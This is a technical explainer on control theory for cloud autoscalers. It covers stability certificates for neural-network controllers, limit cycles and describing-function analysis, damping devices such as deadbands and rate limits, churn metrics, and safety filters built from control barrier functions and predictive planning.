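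A neural network contains many nonlinear activation functions, each with its own sector. The output of a ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, always lies between zero and its input. So does the output of tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Both therefore satisfy w(v − w) ≥ 0, where v is the input and w is the output. The certificate needs one weight per neuron.

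Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, carry this out for a general linear plant in four steps:

1. Collect the plant's state x and the outputs of all neurons in one vector s. The next state is then a linear function of s, written Fs, and the present state is x = Es, where the matrix E picks out the first part of s.
2. Multiply each neuron's sector inequality by an unknown weight that is zero or positive, and add them up. The sum has the form sᵀMs ≥ 0, where M depends on the weights.
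3. Measure the size of a deviation by V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is an unknown matrix that makes V positive for every nonzero x.
4. Search for P and the weights such that FᵀPF − ρ²EᵀPE + M has no positive eigenvalue, for some ρ below 1.

Multiplying the matrix in the last step by s on both sides shows that V at the next step is at most ρ² times V now, so every deviation decays to zero. When the network is fixed, the unknowns enter linearly, so a standard semidefinite program solver can search for them. If the solver finds no solution, the loop may still be stable, because the sector bounds admit many curves other than the network's own. A telemetry lag adds past backlogs to x but leaves the method unchanged.

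Some components satisfy such an inequality only when it is summed over time. A delay may produce a large output when its present input is zero, but the sum of its squared outputs never exceeds the sum of its squared inputs. A quadratic inequality on a sum or integral over time is called an integral quadratic constraint. Such a constraint can also describe the uncertainty in a disk margin. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, replace the complex number δ with an unknown component whose total squared output is at most α² times its total squared input. This component may be nonlinear or change over time. They add its constraint to those of the neurons and test the combined matrix inequality. Repeating the test with different values of α gives the largest disk margin that the method can certify.

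If the sector's lower edge is zero, the policy's overall correction can have zero slope, so an excess in the queue may never drain and no certificate of shrinking deviations exists. Server limits cause the same problem at large backlogs. With 1,000 arrivals per interval, a cluster of 120 servers can reduce the backlog by at most 200 requests per interval, so a backlog of 50,000 cannot shrink by 20% in one interval under any policy. The certificate can therefore hold only up to some backlog, and the engineer must prove separately that the backlog stays below that limit.

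The small-gain test is a cruder certificate that describes the policy with one number. Suppose the loop has a lag of one interval and the policy's correction is a linear part, 0.4e, plus a remainder. With only the linear part, the loop amplifies a disturbance at any frequency by at most 2.72 times. If the remainder is always smaller than e/2.72 = 0.367e, each trip around the loop weakens the disturbance until it dies out. This certifies every policy whose correction lies between 0.033e and 0.767e. A linear rule with a gain of 0.8 is stable but fails the test, because the test ignores the remainder's actual timing and assumes the worst possible timing.

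### Training with a guaranteed margin

If a trained policy has no certificate, one option is to change the policy. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler built this into training. A reinforcement learning step first changes the network to raise its reward. The program then looks for a certificate that the new network has the required disk margin, and keeps the network if it finds one. Otherwise, it projects the network onto the set of certified networks, replacing it with a nearby one that satisfies the matrix inequality.

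The projection is harder than the check because the network's weights are also unknown, and they multiply the unknown matrix P. A solver cannot handle such products efficiently. The method changes variables so that the inequality becomes linear in almost all the unknowns, and holds the weight of the uncertainty constraint fixed during the projection.

In one simulated experiment, a controller moved a cart carrying a flexible rod and observed only the position of the rod's tip. It had to keep deviations and control effort small while maintaining a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees stability for gain changes of up to about 40% or phase changes of up to 20°. Averaged over three runs per controller, unconstrained neural networks received a reward of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,000. The network with a guaranteed margin received about 2,250, which is a quarter less than the unconstrained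 networks but 50% more than the roughly 1,500 received by a linear controller with the same guarantee.

The certificate uses a simpler model with a rigid rod, although training used the flexible one. It therefore guarantees stability for the rigid model under changes inside the disk. Flexing whose effect falls outside the disk could still destabilise the loop. The plant model must also be known and linear, apart from parts that quadratic constraints can describe. The network cannot have biases, the constant terms normally added before each activation function, because a bias could move the equilibrium.

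### Certificates since 2025

Later work relaxes several of these restrictions. Calafiore and El Ghaoui allow biases by applying the sector bounds to differences between the current signals and their equilibrium values. An autoscaler needs biases because it has to run about 100 servers even when the deviation is zero. Calafiore and El Ghaoui train a network, test it with the matrix inequality, and retrain it if it fails. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so an engineer could apply the same test to a policy from any reinforcement learning program.

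They also show why a certified network may be worth the effort. For one unstable plant with a limited actuator, they prove that a two-neuron network has a cost of 0.361, while every linear controller has a cost of at least 0.417. The network does better because it can respond strongly near the target and level off at the actuator's limit, whereas a linear controller that stays within the limit at the largest deviation must respond weakly near the target.

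The size of the network is another restriction, because the matrix inequality grows with the total number of neurons. The small-gain test avoids this by reducing the network to one number, but it rejects many stable loops. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) develops a test between the two, whose size depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the number of layers. The test allows biases and covers uncertain components such as delays and limited actuators. In a loop that passes, any two runs under the same inputs approach each other, but guaranteeing that they settle at a fixed point takes a further assumption.

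For nonlinear plants, the sector bounds can be the main weakness. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) compares two ways of certifying a controller for an inverted pendulum with limited torque. One uses quadratic constraints, and the other uses α,β-CROWN, a program that divides the state space into boxes and bounds the network's behaviour in each. With the same controller and the same function V, α,β-CROWN certified a set of starting states 51 times as large as quadratic constraints did. Retraining the controller and V raised this to 78 times. When the guarantee had to hold for every gain between 0.75 and 1.25 times the nominal one, the set certified after retraining was ten times as large as the one from quadratic constraints. Training and checking in that case took 115 minutes, compared with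 about two seconds for quadratic constraints, even though the pendulum and its controller had only four state variables in total.

Tighter constraints can recover part of this loss. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) uses the exact shape of a single ReLU and its behaviour over time, and reports larger certified margins than earlier constraints gave, sometimes much larger. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends the approach to layers of ReLUs, and notes that methods for training controllers still rely on constraints that cover only one instant at a time. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) covers plants in which the state and the action multiply each other, but guarantees stability only near the equilibrium.

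A controller can also handle delay outside the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) trains a policy without delay and deploys it with a Smith predictor, which uses a model of the plant to compensate for a constant, known delay. An autoscaler could use one if its telemetry lag were steady, but if the lag grew under load, the prediction would be wrong under heavy load, when it matters most.

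The practical choice for an autoscaler today is to calculate disk margins at several operating points and then simulate a grid of gains and lags. A certificate is worth seeking if the policy is small and the operator has a good model of the plant. The rod and pendulum experiments are weak evidence of how often that search would succeed on a queue, which cannot fall below zero and whose servers come in whole numbers.

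### Loops that feed each other

Large systems have many controllers, and testing one loop at a time can mislead in the same way as testing gain and delay separately. Seiler and colleagues describe a simplified spinning satellite with two control inputs. Each loop, tested with the other unchanged, tolerates any increase in gain and has a phase margin of 90°. But multiplying one gain by 0.9 and the other by 1.1 makes the satellite unstable. A multi-loop disk margin accounts for this by allowing all inputs to change at once. For the satellite it is only 0.0997, which guarantees stability for gain changes of about 10%.

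That calculation needs a model of the whole system. Bilal and colleagues use a small-gain test that needs only bounds on the traffic between services. In their design, each service announces an upper bound on the traffic it will send, and the receiving service adds that bound to its workload envelope. If traffic can circulate among services, the envelopes depend on each other, and the test determines whether a consistent, finite set of envelopes exists.

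Suppose that raising service A's envelope by 100 requests raises service B's by 80, and that raising B's by 100 raises A's by 110, because B retries some of its calls to A. The cross gains are 0.8 and 1.1, and they form the matrix

[ 0  1.1 ; 0.8  0 ]

The test requires the spectral radius of this matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, to be below 1. For two services, the spectral radius is the square root of the product of the cross gains, here √0.88 ≈ 0.94, so the test passes. An extra 100 external requests at A come back as 88, then 77, and so on, raising A's envelope by 100/(1 − 0.88) ≈ 833.

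If more retries raise the second gain from 1.1 to 1.3, the spectral radius becomes √1.04 = 1.02. Each increase then comes back 4% larger, so no finite envelopes satisfy both services and the guarantee no longer holds. When the second gain is 1.2, the test still succeeds, but 100 extra requests at A raise its envelope by 2,500, which few clusters could serve. In simulations by Bilal and colleagues, the calculation took longer to converge near the limit, and delays rose sharply. An operator should therefore log the spectral radius as well as the test result.

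They also give a quicker test that uses matrix norms, such as the largest column sum, instead of the spectral radius. It would fail even at the original gains, because one column sums to 1.1. When the main test fails, they suggest widening the envelopes or keeping only each service's local guarantee. Wider envelopes cannot help while the gains stay at 0.8 and 1.3, because any increase still comes back around the loop larger than it started. To restore the guarantee for the network, the operator has to reduce one of the gains, for example by limiting retries so that the second gain stays below 1/0.8 = 1.25.

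## Predicting and reducing oscillation

Stability margins don't show how large or how fast the swings become once a loop crosses its limit. Take the unstable autoscaler with a gain of 0.5 and a lag of three intervals, and suppose the operator allows it between 80 and 120 servers. The correction can then never exceed 200 requests per interval, and the backlog's deviation from its target of 500 can settle into this repeating sequence:

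500, 450, 300, 100, −100, −300, −450, −500, −450, −300, −100, 100, 300, 450

The queue swings between empty and 1,000 requests every 14 intervals, although arrivals never change. This is a limit cycle.

### How limit cycles arise

The server limits in this example are a form of saturation. A deviation of 500 gets the same 20 extra servers as a deviation of 400, so the correction per request weakens as the swings grow. The swings stop growing when the average correction is just weak enough to put the loop at its stability limit.

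A threshold rule has the opposite problem because it responds at full strength to the smallest deviation. If the rule adds a fixed number of servers whenever the backlog is above target and removes them whenever the backlog is below, any lag makes the rule overshoot. A safety filter that acts at a threshold or a rule that switches between two controllers can create a limit cycle in the same way.

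Whole-number server counts can cause cycles even without lag. Suppose 1,004 requests arrive per interval and each server clears 10. The backlog grows by 4 requests per interval with 100 servers and shrinks by 6 with 101, so no fixed number keeps it steady. An autoscaler that adds one server per 20 excess requests, rounded to the nearest whole server, alternates between 100 and 101. The backlog varies by only 8 requests, but the server count changes in four of every five intervals. The Kubernetes rule avoids this cycle when it scales on processor use. If demand requires 2.4 replicas, it rounds up to three and stays there.

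Telemetry lag largely determines the period of an oscillation. In *Self-sustained oscillations in discrete-time relay feedback systems*, Tong, Grussler and Chong (2025) studied controllers that switch between two levels, acting on a plant whose response to an input fades steadily, as a smoothed processor reading does. They prove that no cycle with a single peak can exist if the plant responds within the same step. With a longer delay, and a response that fades ever more slowly, any such cycle longer than the delay has a period between twice the delay and four times the delay plus two steps. The same loop can also have shorter cycles; with a delay of six steps and a plant that retains a tenth of its response at each step, it can repeat every 12 steps or every 4, depending on how it starts. The theorem doesn't cover a queue, where an excess request stays until a server removes it.

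### Telling a limit cycle from noise and from a periodic workload

Random arrivals also make a backlog rise and fall. A loop just inside its stability limit amplifies these fluctuations most strongly near its natural period, so the logs may show fairly regular swings even without a limit cycle. A job that runs every minute can likewise cause regular swings in a stable loop.

The clearest way to distinguish a limit cycle from swings caused by noise or a periodic workload is to simulate the loop with constant arrivals, since those swings die out and a limit cycle continues. Doubling the random variation in arrivals also helps, because it doubles the swings that variation causes in a nearly linear loop but leaves a limit cycle's amplitude roughly unchanged. A limit cycle's period depends on the lag, whereas swings caused by a job that runs every minute keep a one-minute period whatever the lag.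 Logs alone can be misleading when the workload's period is close to the loop's own, because the limit cycle can lock to the workload's period.

### The describing-function method

Suppose a larger service receives a steady 400 requests per second. A threshold scaler provides capacity for 450 per second when its backlog reading is above the target of 1,000 and for 350 when it is below. Each reading is 10 seconds old. The describing-function method predicts the size and period of the resulting backlog cycle by treating every signal in the loop as a sine wave.

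Suppose the backlog swings around its target as a sine wave of amplitude A. The scaler responds with a square wave of height M = 50 requests per second. A square wave is a sum of sine waves, and the largest has the same period as the square wave and an amplitude of 4M/π = 63.7. The method keeps this one and ignores the rest. The scaler's describing function is the ratio of this output to the input:

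N(A) = 4M/(πA) = 63.7/A

This is an effective gain that falls as the swing grows. Let ω be the frequency of the swing in radians per second. A queue turns a sine wave in removals into a sine wave in backlog that is 1/ω times as large and 90° late, and the lag adds another 10ω radians. As in the calculation of margins, the swing sustains itself if it returns at full size and 180° late:

- The lag must contribute the remaining 90°, so 10ω = π/2 and ω = 0.157. The period is 2π/ω = 40 seconds.
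- The swing must return at full size, so N(A)/ω = 1 and A = 63.7/0.157 = 405 requests.

*Amplitude response and square wave describing functions* (Chaffey and Forni, 2024) gives the general condition as G(iω) N = −1, where G is the response of the linear part of the loop. An engineer can plot G for all frequencies and −1/N for all amplitudes as curves in the complex plane and look for an intersection. The cycle here is stable because a larger swing gets a weaker correction and shrinks, while a smaller swing grows.

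When the backlog rises past its target, the scaler takes 10 seconds to respond, and another 50 × 10 = 500 requests accumulate in that time. The backlog then falls at the same rate, returns to the target after 10 seconds and overshoots it by 500. The exact cycle has a period of 40 seconds, as predicted, but its amplitude is 500 requests instead of 405.

The difference comes from the sine waves that the method leaves out. The backlog follows a triangle wave, which is the sum of a sine wave of amplitude 405 and faster ones of amplitude 45, 16, 8 and so on. Their peaks coincide, so the amplitudes add up to 500. The predicted period is exact because the triangle wave crosses the target at the same moments as its largest sine wave.

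Both calculations assume that the scaler reads the backlog continuously. If it checks only every 15 seconds, it reacts between 10 and 25 seconds after the backlog crosses a threshold, and the overshoot can range from 500 to 1,250 requests. Lag also shifts switching thresholds in hardware. *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) describes an experiment in which a controller set to switch at ±0.1 radians per second switched at ±0.2.

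For the autoscaler limited to between 80 and 120 servers, the method does better. The correction levels off at a deviation of c = 400, and the effective gain for larger swings is

N(A) = k × (2/π) × [arcsin(c/A) + (c/A)√(1 − (c/A)²)]

With k = 0.5, this falls to 0.445 at A = 505. Since 0.445 is the stability limit for a lag of three intervals, the predicted peak is 505, and the exact sequence above peaks at 500. The prediction is closer here because this correction is much smoother than a square wave.

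### When the prediction fails

The method works best if the plant weakens the faster sine waves. Medvedeva, Franci and Castaños (2025) state this condition in *Formalizing Neuromorphic Control Systems*, where they apply the method to a controller that pushes a pendulum with a pulse each time it passes its lowest point. A queue meets the condition fairly well. The next sine wave in a square wave is a third as large as the main one, and the queue shrinks it by another factor of three relative to the main one. Processor use doesn't accumulate as a queue does, so it jumps whenever the number of servers jumps. For oscillations that are nearly square, Chaffey and Forni developed a version of the method that uses square waves throughout.

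Asymmetry is another source of error. *Analyzing Oscillators using Describing Functions* (2017) predicted the amplitude of one electronic oscillator almost exactly. For another with an asymmetric response, it predicted a total swing of about 80, but the actual swing was about 115. The calculation had to estimate the centre of the oscillation as well as its size. Most autoscalers are asymmetric because they add servers faster than they remove them and the backlog cannot fall below zero.

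Errors also grow with the strength of the nonlinearity. *Describing Function-based Approximations of Biomolecular Systems* (2013) found this for a standard test oscillator and calculated bounds on the predicted amplitude. An engineer should treat the prediction as a range.

The method's most dangerous error is failing to predict an oscillation that can occur. Some loops are stable for every constant gain in a certain range but can sustain an oscillation when the gain varies with the deviation within that range. If the policy responds only to the current reading, its effective gain always lies in that range, so the method predicts no oscillation.

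### Probing a learned policy

A neural network has no formula like 4M/(πA), but an engineer can measure its describing function by feeding it sine waves:

1. Hold arrivals constant, let the simulated loop settle, and record the backlog and the number of servers.
2. Disconnect the policy from the plant. Replace its backlog reading with the settled value plus A sin(2πt/P), where P is the period in intervals. Discard the first few cycles, then record the servers it requests over n intervals that cover whole cycles.
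3. Let u(t) be the extra requests that those servers would clear. Calculate b = (2/n) Σ u(t) sin(2πt/P) and a = (2/n) Σ u(t) cos(2πt/P). The describing function is N = (b + ia)/A.
4. Repeat this for amplitudes from a few requests to the largest plausible backlog and for periods from about 4 to 60 intervals.
5. Look for a combination at which |N| / (2 sin(π/P)) = 1 and the total delay, 90° + (d + ½) × 360°/P minus the angle of N, equals 180°. Here d is the telemetry lag.
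6. Reconnect the policy and simulate the loop with constant arrivals, starting from deviations well below and well above the predicted amplitude.

The last step is essential because the method can miss cycles. The engineer should also compare the policy's average output during the probe with what demand requires. If they differ, the swing has a different centre, and the engineer has to repeat the probe around it. If the policy chooses actions at random, as policies trained with PPO usually do, the engineer needs several runs to average out the randomness.

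In operation, latency, processor use and the current number of servers change together with the backlog. If the probe varies only the backlog, the network receives combinations of readings that never occur in operation. The engineer should use the plant model to calculate the other readings for each backlog value.

Some policies choose a change of −1, 0 or +1 servers instead of a total number. The server count accumulates these changes, which delays the wave by about 90°, and the queue delays it by another 90°. Any further lag takes the combined delay past 180°. Such a policy can stabilise the queue only if it also responds to the backlog's trend or to the number of servers already running. The probe therefore has to measure the whole path from backlog to server count.

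### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that summarises past observations, and updates it at every step. The policy's response to a sine wave depends on the wave's period as well as its amplitude, and the hidden state could keep an oscillation going after the original cause has disappeared.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found cycles in the hidden states of policies trained to solve mazes and play simple video games. The cycles appeared with three kinds of network and two training methods. When the researchers disturbed the hidden state or the environment, the policy soon returned to its cycle. They also ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance, and found that the gap between them shrank on average for trained policies but grew for untrained networks.

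The task's repeated restarts gave these cycles an external rhythm, so they are weak evidence that a recurrent autoscaler would oscillate under constant demand. However, a regular batch job could create a similar rhythm, and the policy might keep following it for a while after the job's schedule changed.

Two tests can detect an oscillation that the policy itself generates. One is to hold every observation constant and check whether the requested number of servers still varies. The other is to start two closed-loop simulations at different points in the oscillation. The simulations usually synchronize if an external rhythm drives the oscillation, but they stay out of phase if it is self-sustained.

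Some policies that use recurrent networks carry no hidden state between decisions. The autoscaler trained in *Learning to Remember* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) resets its hidden state at every decision, then reads the last eight observations, one per minute. Its network therefore cannot sustain an oscillation when observations are constant, but the feedback loop between the autoscaler and the system it scales still can.

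### Damping devices and their costs

If a loop oscillates because its gain or lag is too high, lowering either one removes the cause, but a lower gain leaves the backlog further above target after a lasting rise in demand. Operators more often add a device that suppresses changes in the number of servers.

A deadband ignores small deviations. Suppose the threshold scaler matches capacity to demand whenever the backlog reading is within D requests of the target, and adds or removes 50 requests per second of capacity outside this band. *An Approach for the Qualitative Graphical Representation of the Describing Function* (2026) covers this kind of response, a relay with a threshold. Its effective gain is zero inside the band, rises steeply at the edge and falls again for larger swings:

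N(A) = (4M/(πA)) √(1 − (D/A)²)

For D = 200, two amplitudes satisfy the condition for a cycle, 262 and 309. Swings smaller than the first die out and larger ones settle near the second, so the loop may run for weeks without oscillating until a burst starts the cycle. The exact amplitude of that cycle is 500 − D = 300. The method predicts that a band wider than 203 prevents the cycle, but the true figure is 250. An engineer who trusted the prediction and set D = 220 could still get swings of 280 requests.

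The band also delays the response to a surge. If demand exceeds capacity by 25 requests per second, the backlog takes 10 seconds to cross a band of 250 requests, and that measurement reaches the scaler 10 seconds later. By then the backlog is 500 requests above target, twice what it would be if the scaler responded to any measured excess.

With Kubernetes' default 10% tolerance and a target of 60% processor use, use can rise to 66% before the autoscaler adds replicas, so the main drawback is less spare capacity. Kubernetes' *KEP-4951* (2024), the design document for adjustable tolerances, notes that 10% of a very large deployment can be hundreds of replicas and that the tolerance can slow the response to surges. The feature it describes, which became stable in version 1.37, lets operators set separate tolerances for adding and removing replicas. The document also warns that a tolerance below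 10% can make an autoscaler scale up and down as often as every 30 seconds.

A stabilisation window makes the autoscaler wait before it acts on a new recommendation. The five-minute Kubernetes default applies only to removing replicas, so it doesn't slow the response to a surge, but it can prolong an overshoot. Suppose 100 replicas are running, the readings are two intervals old and demand rises by 20%. The bare Kubernetes rule applies the same increase three times before the readings show any effect, going from 100 to 120, 144 and 173 replicas. The window then keeps the 53 surplus replicas for at least five minutes, which uses about 4.4 replica-hours. When scaling on processor use, Kubernetes reduces such overshoots by assuming that replicas still starting up use no processor time.

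A window for adding servers is more dangerous. If it lasts one minute and arrivals exceed capacity by 300 requests per interval, another 1,200 requests accumulate while the autoscaler waits.

A rate limit caps how fast the number of servers can change. The Kubernetes default rarely restricts scaling up, because it allows the autoscaler to add four replicas or double their number every 15 seconds, whichever is more. A strict limit can let a long queue build up during a surge. If the surge requires 30 more servers, the limit is five per interval, and each server handles 10 requests per interval, the queue grows by 250 + 200 + 150 + 100 + 50 = 750 requests before capacity catches up.

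A rate limit can even cause oscillation. With a gain of 0.4 and a lag of three intervals, the website's autoscaler is stable, and a queue 500 requests above target eventually returns to it. If the server count can change by only one per interval, the same deviation makes the queue keep swinging between empty and 1,000 requests every 40 intervals, or ten minutes. This happens because the autoscaler is still adding servers when the excess is nearly gone, and then cannot remove them fast enough. The engineer should include any rate limit when probing the policy.

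A penalty on changes lowers the reward during training whenever the policy changes the number of servers. Shaikh and colleagues set the penalty at 0.1 per replica for changes of up to two replicas and 0.5 per replica for larger ones, then multiply it by a weight of 0.08. A jump of ten replicas therefore lowers the reward by 0.4, while ten single steps lower it by 0.08 in total. This favours a gradual response, even when a surge requires a sudden one. The penalty also doesn't guarantee stability in operation, because the trained policy can still make large changes on an unfamiliar workload.

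If surges are the main danger to a service, a stabilization window for removing servers is the best measure to try first, because it increases spending rather than delay.

### What counting scaling changes can show

Recent studies often measure stability by how much the number of replicas changes. Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, tested a learned autoscaler with and without smoothing. The smoothed version closes 60% of the gap between the current and required number of replicas each minute, so it covers 84% of a sudden increase after two minutes. Smoothing cut the number of scaling changes from 3,785 to 2,488, and the share of requests that missed their response-time target fell from 17.7% to 11.8%. The simulation left out the time replicas take to start, which would add to the delay that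 smoothing causes in a surge, so these results may understate the drawbacks of smoothing.

Counting how often the number of servers changes ignores the size of each change. The harmless cycle between 100 and 101 servers changes the number in 80% of intervals. The cycle between 80 and 120 servers, which repeatedly fills and empties the queue, changes it in only 71%, so it looks more stable. Churn, the sum of the sizes of the changes, is 0.8 servers per interval for the first cycle and 5.7 for the second, which correctly shows that the second is less stable.

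Churn can still be misleading, as Shaikh and colleagues found when they replayed traces from Microsoft's Azure Functions on two Kubernetes clusters, with 1,000 one-minute steps per test. They compared their policy with a simpler recurrent policy, the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, and KEDA, which scales in response to events such as incoming requests.

| Autoscaler | Churn | Average replicas | Steps with mean latency within 50 ms |
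|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler recurrent policy | 52 | 1.3 | 49.6% |
| Standard Kubernetes | 97 | 1.5 | 43.5% |
| Shaikh and colleagues' policy | 929 | 11.7 | 98.8% |
| KEDA | 2,230 and 2,325 | 47 and 48 | 100% |

The two autoscalers with the least churn had the worst latency. The simpler policy ran two replicas or fewer 96% of the time and hardly responded to surges. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that churn "alone is not a reliable indicator of stability". KEDA's results also support this conclusion. It had the most churn but never exceeded the latency limit, though it used four times as many replicas as the learned policy.

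The comparison is weaker evidence for the value of learning. The learned policy set the processor target of the Kubernetes autoscaler, usually to 30%. The standard autoscaler in the test had a fixed target of 50%. A fixed target of 30% might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the test did not include one. The standard autoscaler also ran only once, on one cluster, with a scale-down window of 30 seconds instead of the default five minutes.

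An operator should therefore read churn alongside latency or backlog, and compare it with the changes that demand required. If the needed number of servers rose from 100 to 150 and fell back to 100, a churn of 100 was unavoidable. In a simulation with constant arrivals, the required churn is zero, so any churn that persists after the loop has settled comes from rounding, randomness in the policy or a limit cycle.

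## Building a filter that corrects unsafe actions

A loop that does not oscillate can still let its queue grow past the cap, for example when unfamiliar traffic leads the policy to order too few servers. A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes unsafe ones before the plant executes them. The main designs treat an action as safe only if it leaves the plant in a state from which another safe action exists. Control engineers call a set of states control invariant if, from every state in the set, some allowed action keeps the plant inside it.

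### One interval, step by step

Take again the smaller service with an envelope of 500 requests per interval. Its backlog is 700, its cap is 1,000, and its servers can clear at most 550 requests per interval. To keep the next backlog within the cap, the servers must remove at least

700 + 500 − 1,000 = 200 requests

The operator has also set the recovery rule described earlier, known as a drift condition, with a threshold of 600 and a margin of 20. This rule requires the servers to remove at least 520, and it applies because it is the larger of the two requirements. If the policy proposes 120 removals, the filter raises this to 520, the nearest permitted value, and the next backlog is at most 680. A proposal of 540 would pass unchanged.

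When several queues share the servers, helping one may mean taking capacity from another. Suppose the servers can make 550 removals in total, queue A needs at least 100 and queue B at least 200, and the policy proposes 500 for A and 50 for B. Raising B to 200 without reducing A would take 700 removals, which exceeds the capacity. The filter therefore chooses 350 for A and 200 for B, the permitted pair with the smallest sum of squared differences from the proposal. Minimising a sum of squares under linear limits is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly.

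### When no permitted action exists

Suppose the envelope of the single queue rises to 600. The cap requires 300 removals and the drift condition requires 620, but the servers can clear only 550. The filter must either shed 70 requests, by refusing or dropping them, or report that the requirements are infeasible. Bilal and colleagues test feasibility by subtracting the most that each queue may shed from its required removals and checking whether the remainder fits within the capacity and any service floors. If the service may shed 100 requests, 520 removals remain and the requirements are feasible, but if it may shed only 50, the remaining 570 exceed the capacity.

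An infeasible interval does not necessarily push the backlog over the cap. In this example, the backlog rises to at most 750 if the service runs at full capacity. But if 600 requests keep arriving each interval and the service sheds none, the backlog grows by 50 per interval and exceeds the cap in the seventh interval, whatever the filter does.

The filter still has to choose an action. Bilal and colleagues let it fall short of the requirements, and minimise the squared distance from the policy's proposal plus a weight w times the shortfall. The weight needs care. If the policy proposes 120 removals and the service may not shed, the filter minimises

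(removals − 120)² + w (620 − removals)

The minimum is at 120 + w/2 removals, up to the capacity. With w = 100, the filter would clear only 170 requests in an emergency and leave capacity for another 380 unused. It uses the full 550 only if w is at least 860. A safer rule minimises the shortfall first, then the distance from the proposal.

A different failure occurs when arrivals breach the envelope. Suppose the envelope is 500, the filter has ordered 520 removals, and 900 requests arrive. The backlog reaches 700 + 900 − 520 = 1,080, which exceeds the cap. Even full capacity would have left 1,050, so no action in that interval could have prevented the violation. In the next interval, the cap rule requires 580 removals, which is more than capacity, so the filter reports infeasibility. The service can still recover. If it runs at full capacity and arrivals return to within the envelope, the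 backlog falls to at most 1,030 after one interval and 980 after two.

### Control barrier functions

The cap rule requires no removals until the backlog exceeds 500, and then it requires one more for each extra request. A control barrier function can make the filter act earlier and more gradually. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside. For the queue, h can be the room left under the cap, 1,000 minus the backlog. The filter then requires

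h(next) ≥ (1 − s) h(now), with 0 < s ≤ 1

so that the queue can use up at most a fraction s of the remaining room in one interval. For the queue this works out as

removals ≥ envelope − s × h(now)

At a backlog of 700, h is 300. With s = 1 the filter requires 200 removals, as the cap rule does, and with s = 0.2 it requires 440. The formula also covers recovery. After the breach, h is −80, and with s = 0.2 the filter requires 516 removals. The servers can remove that many, so the filter reports no infeasibility.

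In robotics the plant usually moves in continuous time, so the condition limits how fast h may fall instead of how much it falls per step. Of the actions that meet the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the proposal, which is a quadratic program if the action enters the equations of motion linearly. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* that a digital controller may violate the limits between samples because it holds each action until the next sample. The queue filter has the same problem. If all 500 requests arrive at the start of an interval, the backlog briefly exceeds the cap, reaching 1,200, even though it ends the interval below the cap.

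The filter can avoid most of the computation. Once it knows which limits are binding, an explicit formula gives the action, and a quick check shows whether the same limits still bind at the next step. In a simulated aircraft, the filter had to search for the binding limits only 8 times in 3,000 steps.

This design needs a model that predicts one step ahead and a function h whose safe set is control invariant. Finding h is the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes safe sets for nonlinear plants, but it is typically practical only with fewer than six state variables. For linear plants, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) builds h from any convex invariant set that contains the target. This h is 1 at the target and falls steadily to 0 at the edge of the set.

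With the quadratic program solved in advance for every case, the filter for an electric motor with two state variables needed at most 28 microseconds of each 150-microsecond cycle. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, the filter took 3.4 milliseconds on average. Restricting the shape of the invariant set made it possible to find one for the pendulums in about a second, while a classical method had not finished a comparable calculation after 24 hours.

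### Predictive filters

The cap rule assumes that the number of removals can change immediately, but servers take time to start. Suppose the running servers clear 400 requests per interval and new ones take two intervals to start. A backlog of 900 is below the cap, but it can reach 1,100 before new servers start. The filter therefore has to plan ahead and reject actions that lead to such states.

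In each interval, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of actions. The first must be as close as possible to the policy's proposal. The rest form a plan that keeps the plant within its limits and brings it to a terminal set, a small set of states where a known simple controller can keep it indefinitely. The filter executes the first action and plans again in the next interval. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the previous one, according to *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a survey, adds that a plan may also end in a safe state the plant has visited before.

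The plan requires either a model that is accurate over many steps or a bound on the model's errors. Since errors accumulate, the 2018 design surrounds the predicted path with a widening tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and tightens the limits to match. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that small deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softer limits. This problem always has a solution, which leads the plant back to states where the original filter works.

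The filter doesn't have to compute the set of safe states in advance, but it does more computation at run time. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that the planning problem is a quadratic program for linear plants with linear limits, and a nonconvex program, which is harder to solve reliably, for nonlinear plants. In a simulated car with six state variables, a filter that Wabersich and colleagues built from a barrier and an 80-step plan took about 6 milliseconds per step.

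### Testing a fallback controller

A filter can also simulate one fixed plan instead of searching for the best one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes this method, model predictive shielding, as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter. The plan is to take the proposed action, then immediately hand over to a simple, trusted fallback controller. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and reaches the terminal set, the action leads to a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback controller can keep the plant safe, and the filter allows it. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over at once, which is safe because the previous test already simulated it taking over from the current state.

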